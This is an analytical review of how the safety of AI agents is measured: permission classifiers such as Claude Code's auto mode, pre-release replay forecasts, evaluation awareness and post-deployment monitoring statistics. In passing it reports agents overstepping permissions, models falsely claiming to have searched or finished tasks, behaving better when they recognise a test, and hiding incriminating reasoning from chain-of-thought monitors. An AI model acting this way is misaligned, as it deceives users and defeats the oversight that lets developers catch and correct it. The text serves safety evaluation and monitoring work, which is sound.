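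Anthropic's 17% is best compared with the 70.3%, because both describe actions that the classifier checked. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to a fundamentally different workload and see no contradiction. That seems right, because Anthropic's set contains oversteps that a person noticed in real work, while AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and the classifier has to tell them apart without access to tool output.

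The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so a block carried almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action. Retries somewhat inflate the second figure, because the agent sometimes repeated a blocked restart one service at a time and each new block counted again. Moving the operating point would not have solved the problem. For production systems, where the classifier was stricter, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of acceptable actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

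The agent still completed slightly more tasks safely with auto mode than with no permission checks, 42 of 128 compared with 38. The gain came from service restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19, while safe deletions of stored files fell by one. Each task was run only once, so a net difference of four could easily be due to chance.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether the guard would allow tool calls that AgentDojo's ordinary tasks don't need. Auto mode, now running on Claude Sonnet 5, allowed 30% of these calls when they were weighted by potential harm, and 54% when every call counted equally. An unneeded call isn't always unsafe. For example, looking up a bank balance during an unrelated task counts as unneeded.

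Auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls that the tasks permitted, and it reduced the share of tasks completed from 92.4% to 89.0%. Four research guards that used the same model refused 5% to 32% of permitted calls and allowed 8% to 11% of unneeded calls by weight. Auto mode therefore seems to have a looser operating point than these guards.

The result also depends on who appears to be asking. Sharma and colleagues got the agent to propose each call by putting an instruction in its system prompt, which the developer normally writes. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

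### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

In March, Anthropic called auto mode's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a regression for people who reviewed every action carefully. Most users probably belong to neither group. By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic published two comparisons between auto mode and manual review to support making auto mode the default.

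For the first comparison, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

The published counts also show how the two kinds of review overlap:

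| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If auto mode and a tester had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which were the ones that most needed a second review.

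The strength of this design is that both reviewers reviewed the same commands, and the gap between them is far too large to be due to chance. The testers also didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. But they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous actions in AmPermBench. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases where a person knows which job is theirs and the classifier doesn't.

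The 89% is also hard to generalise because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If the vendor had drawn all 1,053 from a list of 20, auto mode's result would rest on about 20 independent units. Anthropic also reports no false-positive rate from the study.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since those who click through quickly may be more likely to get that far.

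For the second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

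This is the only published comparison that measures harm in real use. It includes the effects of unchecked file edits and of the agent's actions after a block, both of which a test on single commands leaves out.

But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, that 24 in each caused serious harm, and that the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for instance, the pipeline flagged a session just for containing a blocked attempt.

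Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do the same, severe harm will be more common in manual sessions simply because more of them involve production infrastructure. The bias could also run the other way, since users may prefer auto mode for long, unattended jobs that have more chances to go wrong. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm in all their sessions would avoid most of these problems.

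### The rates side by side

The table below also includes the Trajectory Labs evaluation and Apollo's retest of the strengthened classifier.

| Data | Result for unsafe actions | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' tool calls, March | not measured | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions, March | 17% missed | not measured |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% missed | not measured |
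| AmPermBench, actions the classifier checked, April | 70.3% missed | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, all actions, April | 81.0% missed | 19.8% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after changes to the classifier | 7% missed | not published |
| Planted instructions from Trajectory Labs, July | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded per model | not published |
| Commands shown to paid testers, August | 11% missed (testers: 86.4%) | not published |
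| Flagged real sessions, May and June | serious unintended harm in 2.4% (manual: 6.3%) | not published |
| Unneeded calls in AgentDojo, September | 30% allowed, weighted by harm | 1.3–2.5% |

The two figures most likely to represent auto mode come from different data. The 0.4% was measured on routine calls and the 17% on a collection of mistakes. Plotting them as one point on a safety-success frontier combines easy cases from one workload with hard cases from another. Ji and colleagues measured both rates on the same ambiguous requests, and both were far higher.

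A team could use these rates to estimate its own miss rate. If 80% of its agents' unsafe actions resembled Anthropic's 52 and 20% resembled those the classifier checked in AmPermBench, the expected miss rate would be 0.8 × 17.3% + 0.2 × 70.3%, or about 28%. With an even split, it would be about 44%. Few teams know these shares, but even a guess is better than assuming that every unsafe action resembles the 52.

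Some of the spread in the table comes from changes to auto mode. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, checks on whether a code repository is public, and information about unsaved work before commands that could discard it. The April results might be better today with these changes. But the 17% and 70.3% results are only weeks apart, so updates are unlikely to explain much of that gap. A miss rate should be quoted with at least the auto mode version, the source of the unsafe actions, and the false-positive rate on similar work.

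Auto mode has since reached users who are less like the ones Anthropic studied. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and since version 2.1.283 it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

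Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the published data are specifically for Claude Code. People may use the other apps for work that has no version control and where a mistake affects someone outside the company, such as sending a message to a customer. Two of the companies Vorwerck interviewed already make exceptions for communication. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, and at Nuro, an engineer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

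## Estimating deployment rates by replaying real use before release

Researchers wrote or selected the cases behind much of the data on auto mode, so the resulting rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. A developer with an existing product can instead test a new version on its users' recent requests. OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which replays recent conversations using an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

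The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model and draw user messages from them at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
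4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of violation, have a language model grade every reply, and count. The share of replies with a violation is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of real replies with the same prompts and compare the two rates.

Suppose 80 of 200,000 replayed replies contain a false claim about using a tool. The forecast is then 40 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 60 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues divide the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast of 60 and a real rate of 40 would also count as an error of 1.5.

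The sample already has the users' mix of requests, so the developer doesn't need to reweight it by task type. But the rate is per reply, so it usually understates the rate per task.

### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 only supplied conversations to replay, so the forecasts cover the other three models. The forecasts are for 20 kinds of violation. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't.

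Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but only the first was made before release.

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. The baseline was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, so there were 27 comparisons over three releases.

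| Change in the real rate | Replay right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The paper's headline result, 92% for replay against 54% for the baseline, slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the baseline's six errors concern extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no unsafe reply from any of the models, so the baseline predicted no change and was counted as wrong. On the other ten large changes, replay was right nine times and the baseline seven. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance, although a wrong direction matters less there.

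Replay also gives an actual rate, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, with tail errors roughly ten times larger. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is encouraging, but even forecasts that are often wrong by a factor of two would correlate strongly here, because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000.

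A harder test is whether replay forecasts better than assuming that GPT-5.2's real rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of violation, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use replay only where it works. Still, missing a jump in violations usually does more harm than forecasting a stable rate slightly less accurately, and I think replay is worth running for that reason alone.

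The result against the challenging-prompts baseline was better, with 6 wins in 9 (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about 3.

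Calculator hacking is also the method's only success at finding a new kind of misalignment. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. The team knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour.

### A forecast of 4% under a limit of 5%

Suppose replay gives a violation rate of 4% for a configuration and the safety limit is 5%. If that estimate is off by the typical factor of 1.5, the real rate would be either 2.7% or 6%. The configuration stays within the limit only if the real rate is at most 1.25 times the estimate (5/4), so with a typical underestimate it would exceed the limit.

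In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the real rate was more than 1.25 times the forecast for 9 of the 20 kinds of violation. If a 4% forecast were equally reliable, the configuration would have a 45% chance of exceeding the limit. For that chance to be one in 20, the forecast would have to be about 1.4%.

This is probably too pessimistic for a rate as high as 4%. All 20 real rates were below 0.4%, and some forecasts were based on very few cases. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, came from two or three replies if the sample was about 200,000. Among the five kinds with real rates above 100 per 100,000, the median error was only a factor of 1.2, which would turn 4% into 4.8%. But one of those five, fabricated facts, was 2.5 times as common as forecast. A 4% forecast therefore doesn't settle whether the real rate is under a 5% limit, however large the replayed sample is, because more replies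 reduce sampling error but not the simulation's bias.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a third set of replies, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own deployment again in simulation. Differences between these replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the simulation or from chance, while differences from its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users come from the change in conversations.

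The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

The conversations also changed while the model stayed the same. For a typical kind of violation, the weekly rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next (changes to the system prompt may account for some of this). This is a reason to replay only the most recent weeks.

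OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows the method in routine use. OpenAI replayed the same kind of traffic with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then estimated the new model's effect by comparing the two simulations, so that errors common to both would cancel. The GPT-5.5 simulation differed from real GPT-5.5 traffic by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

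Those figures leave out any change in what users ask, so they are not forecast errors. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the simulation so much afterwards that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates. A forecast that nobody can check loses the main advantage of this method. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old version of the simulation running until it has the real rates to compare.

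### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat mostly requires the new model to write a new response. An agent also runs commands, edits files and sends requests, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model make up the tool results, as ToolEmu does. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator had four aids:

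- the original record of the task, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and choosing which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four.

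A result near 50% can also mean that the judge is poor. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by alternately improving the judge's and simulator's prompts over eight rounds. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Even a realistic simulation can change the agent's behavior. For example, a plausible simulated error message can lead the agent to act more safely than the real one would have.

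Whether the violation rates match is therefore more important. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replay predicted more severe violations than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is the best evidence that replay works for agents, although OpenAI did not publish the rates from real use.

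OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts from a larger comparison, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
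| Severity 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Both models would be well below a 5% limit if only severe flags counted as violations, but well above it if all flags did. OpenAI cautions that internal tasks differ from customers' tasks, so the rates do not directly measure safety outside the company.

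### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a safety benchmark will underestimate its violation rate in deployment. Suppose an agent commits violations in 2% of the tasks it identifies as tests and 8% of all other tasks. If it identifies 99% of benchmark tasks as tests, its measured rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 8% ≈ 2.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in deployment is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 8% = 7.7%. Calibrating on held-out benchmark tasks would not correct the underestimate, because the agent would recognise those as tests too.

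Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked separate runs of the model to label complete transcripts as real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen ("metagaming").

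| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replay is much closer to real use than to ordinary tests on all three measures. When labelling transcripts, the model mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The first row, however, shows only what the model can recognise when asked. The model labelled every transcript from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, as a test, but never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning on those tasks.

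The match is worse for agents. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so differences between models may explain part of the gap, and OpenAI considers the 42.6% from the realism test more informative. But Astra's rate is nearly 13 times the original, and a developer would need Astra's own rate in real use to know how much of the gap the simulation caused.

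OpenAI also repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so awareness stated in its reasoning does not explain its advantage, though unstated awareness could.

### Violations that replay misses

Replay finds only what occurs in the sampled conversations. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and raising that chance to 95% would take a replay of 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous contexts more heavily and correcting for the oversampling in the calculation, but they have not tested this.

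The ChatGPT study also excluded business accounts, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may well be more common among users who withheld that permission, in which case the forecasts would be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

Even the users in the sample may change their habits. Once an agent can handle longer jobs, people will give it longer jobs, which last month's records won't include. The check on GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after release, which is early for new habits to form. Each replay also covers only one reply, after a history written by the old model. That history can affect how safely a model acts, as Sun and colleagues found with earlier tasks in a session. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in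 preliminary experiments, but those used chats rather than long agent sessions.

A company launching its first agent has no conversations to replay, and one adding a payment tool to an existing agent has none in which the agent could pay anyone. Both need written tasks or a small trial release to start.

Replay is also weak evidence about attackers. Old records contain a fixed set of attacks that people tried on the old model, and the developer has since trained against many of them.

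Every rate also depends on the grader, and checking the forecast after release does not reveal the grader's mistakes. If the real violation rate is 6% and the grader misses 40% of violations, both the replay and the check after release will show 3.6%. The forecast will match the measured rate even though the configuration's real rate is over the limit.

This risk is growing for misaligned behaviour, because OpenAI's graders rely heavily on the chain of thought and, according to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of Astra's 53% reduction in severe flags could come from violations the monitor no longer recognises. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, several of which judged its actions, so missed violations probably don't explain the whole reduction. People could check by grading a sample of unflagged tasks using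 only the agent's actions.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could take their place. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the replies' violation rates with those in real traffic.

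The forecasts were rough, but better than one might expect from chats two to three years old. When Williams and colleagues ran the test with three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some forecasts were much further off. Including 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts requires a margin of a factor of 11 in either direction.

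Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the grader didn't have access to it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of violation that relate to agentic work than for the rest. These six include false claims about tools and about finished tasks. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

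Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating alignment tests, the two orders were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This could mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency towards unsafe behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll note that Petri's overall score could also mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, instead of the rare and serious ones it targets. An OpenAI model did the grading. Switching to another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but both graders could favour OpenAI's models.

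If an outsider checking a 5% limit used WildChat and got a forecast of 4%, an error of average size would put the actual rate as low as 1.6% or as high as 9.8%. A public collection of recent agent sessions, with the files and tool results needed to replay them, would be more useful, but someone with access to real traffic would first have to test how well the collection predicts violations.

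## Monitoring after deployment and moving the operating point

Once an agent is in use, its developer can observe real tasks instead of forecasting them. The logs show which actions the guard blocked, but someone has to check the actions to find out which blocks were mistakes and which unsafe actions the guard allowed.

### What a block rate shows

Suppose an agent takes ten million actions a month, and one in 10,000 is unsafe. Its guard catches 83% of the unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the acceptable ones. The guard's rates are the March figures for Claude Code's auto mode, which come from two different datasets. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented.

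| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 39,996 | 9,959,004 | 9,999,000 |
| **Total** | 40,826 | 9,959,174 | 10,000,000 |

The guard is right in only 830 of its 40,826 blocks, or 2.0%. In general, if a share π of actions is unsafe, the share of correct blocks is

(catch rate × π) / (catch rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

A low share of correct blocks is tolerable if a wrong block only makes the agent try another route, but it is a serious problem if a person has to review every block, because they will see about 48 wrong blocks for each correct one.

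A monitor whose alerts are mostly correct on test data can give mostly false alerts in deployment if failures are rarer there. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested monitors that detect when an agent has silently given up on a task. In their test data, 87% of runs had failed, and about 98% of their combined monitor's alerts were correct. They calculate that at the same threshold, 25% of its alerts would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% of runs failed. They recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review, with a threshold based on how many alerts the reviewers can handle.

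The block rate is also a poor measure of misses. In the example, the guard blocks 0.408% of actions. If it began catching only 40% of unsafe actions, the block rate would fall to just 0.404%, while misses would rise from 170 to 600 a month. A change in routine work could also raise the false-positive rate to 0.5%, which would increase the block rate by a quarter even if the number of unsafe actions stayed the same.

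User complaints reveal only the misses that somebody noticed. Sessions flagged by a safety pipeline, which Anthropic used to compare auto mode with manual approval, similarly reveal only the misses that the pipeline detected. To estimate the miss rate, the developer has to label a random sample of the actions that the guard allowed.

### How many actions to label

The guard in the example misses about one unsafe action for every 58,600 actions it allows. The developer would have to label about 175,000 randomly chosen actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Estimating the number of misses with a standard error of 20% would take about 1.28 million labels.

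Sampling by risk score can reduce this number. Suppose the riskiest 1% of allowed actions, according to the guard's own score, contain 90% of the misses. The developer labels half of that group and one in 60 of the remaining actions. Each miss in the first group then counts as 2 and each miss in the second as 60, because the estimate is

estimated misses = Σ 1/π_i, summed over the misses found

where π_i is the probability that action i was chosen for labelling. This plan has the same standard error of 20% but needs only about 214,000 labels, a sixth as many.

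More than three quarters of those labels go to actions that look safe. Without them, the developer would never find misses that get a low score from the guard, and a new kind of attack may consist entirely of such misses. If half the misses were outside the riskiest 1%, the same plan would still give the correct estimate on average, but the standard error would rise to 42%.

The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If a labeller wrongly calls one acceptable action in 1,000 unsafe, a simple random sample will contain about 59 false misses for every real one. Everything labelled unsafe therefore needs a second, more careful check, which takes little work because so few actions need it.

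Limits on common violations are much easier to monitor. If 4.5% of tasks contain a violation, a random sample of 1,700 tasks estimates that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. A developer can therefore check a 5% limit on all violations with random samples, but will need risk-based sampling and incident reports for rare, severe violations.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

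Suppose the developer labels a new sample every week and tests whether the violation rate has risen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If each test instead uses all the labels collected so far, the weekly results are correlated and the chance is lower, but it is still about a third for a standard two-sided test.

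An anytime-valid test avoids this, and one way to build it is as a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets before each labelled task that it will contain a violation. The odds are fair if the true violation rate is exactly L, so the developer can expect to make money only if the rate is higher. After n tasks the wealth is

E_n = Π (1 + b · (X_i − L)), multiplied over i = 1 to n

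where X_i is 1 if task i contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet. If the rate never exceeds L, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). For δ = 5%, the developer raises an alarm at 20 dollars and can check as often as they like.

With L = 5% and b = 1.05, each violation doubles the wealth and each clean task reduces it by about 5%. The alarm takes about 145 labelled tasks if the true rate is 10% from the start, and about 800 if it is 7%, even with the best bet for that rate (b = 0.42). The values of L that the bets have not yet ruled out form a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid at every check.

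After a long safe period, this test is slow to raise an alarm. If the rate is 3% for 1,000 tasks, the wealth falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ dollars, and after a jump to 10% the alarm would take another 1,700 tasks. Drift monitors therefore usually restart from 1 dollar whenever the wealth falls below that. But every restart adds a chance of a false alarm, so the 5% guarantee no longer covers the whole deployment. The developer has to use simulation to set an alarm level that keeps the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period acceptable.

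### A threshold that adjusts itself

Instead of raising an alarm, the system can change its own operating point after every task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a rule from earlier work by Lekeufack and colleagues:

λ_next = λ + η · (ℓ − L)

Here λ is the level of caution, η is the step size, and ℓ is the loss on the latest task, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

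Suppose λ starts at 0.5, the guard blocks everything once λ reaches 1, L is 5% and η is 0.1. A violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean task lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean tasks cancel out one violation. Adding up all the changes over T tasks gives

violation rate = L + (λ_T − λ_0) / (η · T)

Since λ cannot rise above 1.095, the violation rate over the first 1,000 tasks is at most 5% + 0.595/100, or about 5.6%. This bound holds for any sequence of tasks, even one an attacker chose, if a cautious enough setting prevents violations. Overman and Bayati found violation rates close to their targets on a modified set of programming tasks and in text-based games.

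However, a rule that stays "close to the target" also uses up the whole allowance of violations. After a run of clean tasks, it keeps loosening the guard until violations return, which is the same problem as setting a fixed threshold at the limit. The guarantee is also weak at first, since the bound after 100 tasks is about 11%. The rule suits frequent, reversible violations, such as edits outside the requested files, but it is unsuitable for preventing wiped databases because it loosens the guard until a database is wiped.

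### Certifying thresholds during deployment

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) adjusts the threshold more cautiously. Its method, CSA, keeps a separate series of bets for each of 15 candidate thresholds. The wealth in each series grows when the outputs its threshold would release are correct, and CSA certifies the threshold once that wealth is high enough. The system uses the loosest certified threshold, and releases nothing if none is certified.

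With a limit of 5% and a bet of 0.5, a correct output adds 2.5% to a threshold's wealth and a wrong one removes almost half. With 15 candidates and δ = 5%, certification requires a wealth of about 490, which takes about 250 correct outputs in a row at this bet.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method under shift by putting medical and mathematics questions in deliberately awkward orders. They tried 16 combinations of data, question order and limit, with ten streams of questions for each. The limit applied to the share of released answers that were wrong.

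| Method | Streams that broke the limit (of 160) | Combinations in which nothing was released (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 |
| NEX-Conf, which allows for some drift | 99 | 0 |
| ACI, a long-run-average method | 135 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 136 | 0 |
| Release everything | 160 | 0 |

CSA never broke the limit, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 combinations. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that CSA stays valid and releases outputs in every combination tested. Its average error rate of 3.2% is also misleadingly low. If the nine combinations without answers were counted as zero, the average in the other seven was about 7.3%.

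However, conformal risk control refused to answer in as many combinations as CSA and still broke the limit in 36 streams, because its guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration set. ACI, a close relative of the self-adjusting rule above, did poorly partly because the comparison doesn't match what it is designed to do. It controls an average over all questions rather than only the released answers, and it lets early results exceed the limit if later ones balance them out.

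Applying CSA to agents would be difficult. The experiments used single answers, which an automatic check graded immediately. Certifying a looser threshold than the current one also requires knowing whether the answers CSA withheld were correct. An agent's blocked action never runs, so a person or model would have to judge what the action would have done.

### Drift alarms without labels

Some monitors check for changes in the guard's inputs or scores, so they need no new labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compares three of them on Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that marks chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. The paper's own monitor uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and raises an alarm when likely errors become more frequent. Score-KS compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with an earlier one.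 ATC counts low-confidence verdicts.

Each test stream began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges. Over the next 19,000, a new category of harmful material grew steadily from 0% to 30% of the traffic. Sandoval and Topcu set each monitor to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream and also ran it on 90 streams without drift.

| Monitor | Drifting streams detected (of 100) | Median share of new material at the alarm | False alarms (of 90 streams) |
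|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu's monitor | 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Score-KS | 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | not reported | not reported | 90 |

The median alarm came after about 420 items of the new material with Sandoval and Topcu's monitor and about 570 with score-KS. The three monitors had the same nominal allowance for false alarms, but their actual false alarms differed. Score-KS raised none, so a looser setting might have made it as fast or faster. The 90 drift-free streams were also variations on a single stream, so the figure of 14 is less certain than it looks.

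ATC failed because low-confidence verdicts made up 6.1% of its calibration data but 7.3% of the later drift-free traffic. Over thousands of items, this small difference triggered an alarm every time. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulation of 17 agents at a bank. A common calibration method, which compares two halves of the reference data, flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents even though nothing about them had changed. The flags disappeared once the calibration used the same sample sizes as the live monitor.

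An alarm from such a monitor shows only that something has changed. The new material could be harmless, or the guard could be handling it well, so the developer needs new labels before concluding that the violation rate has risen.

### Reference data from an older agent

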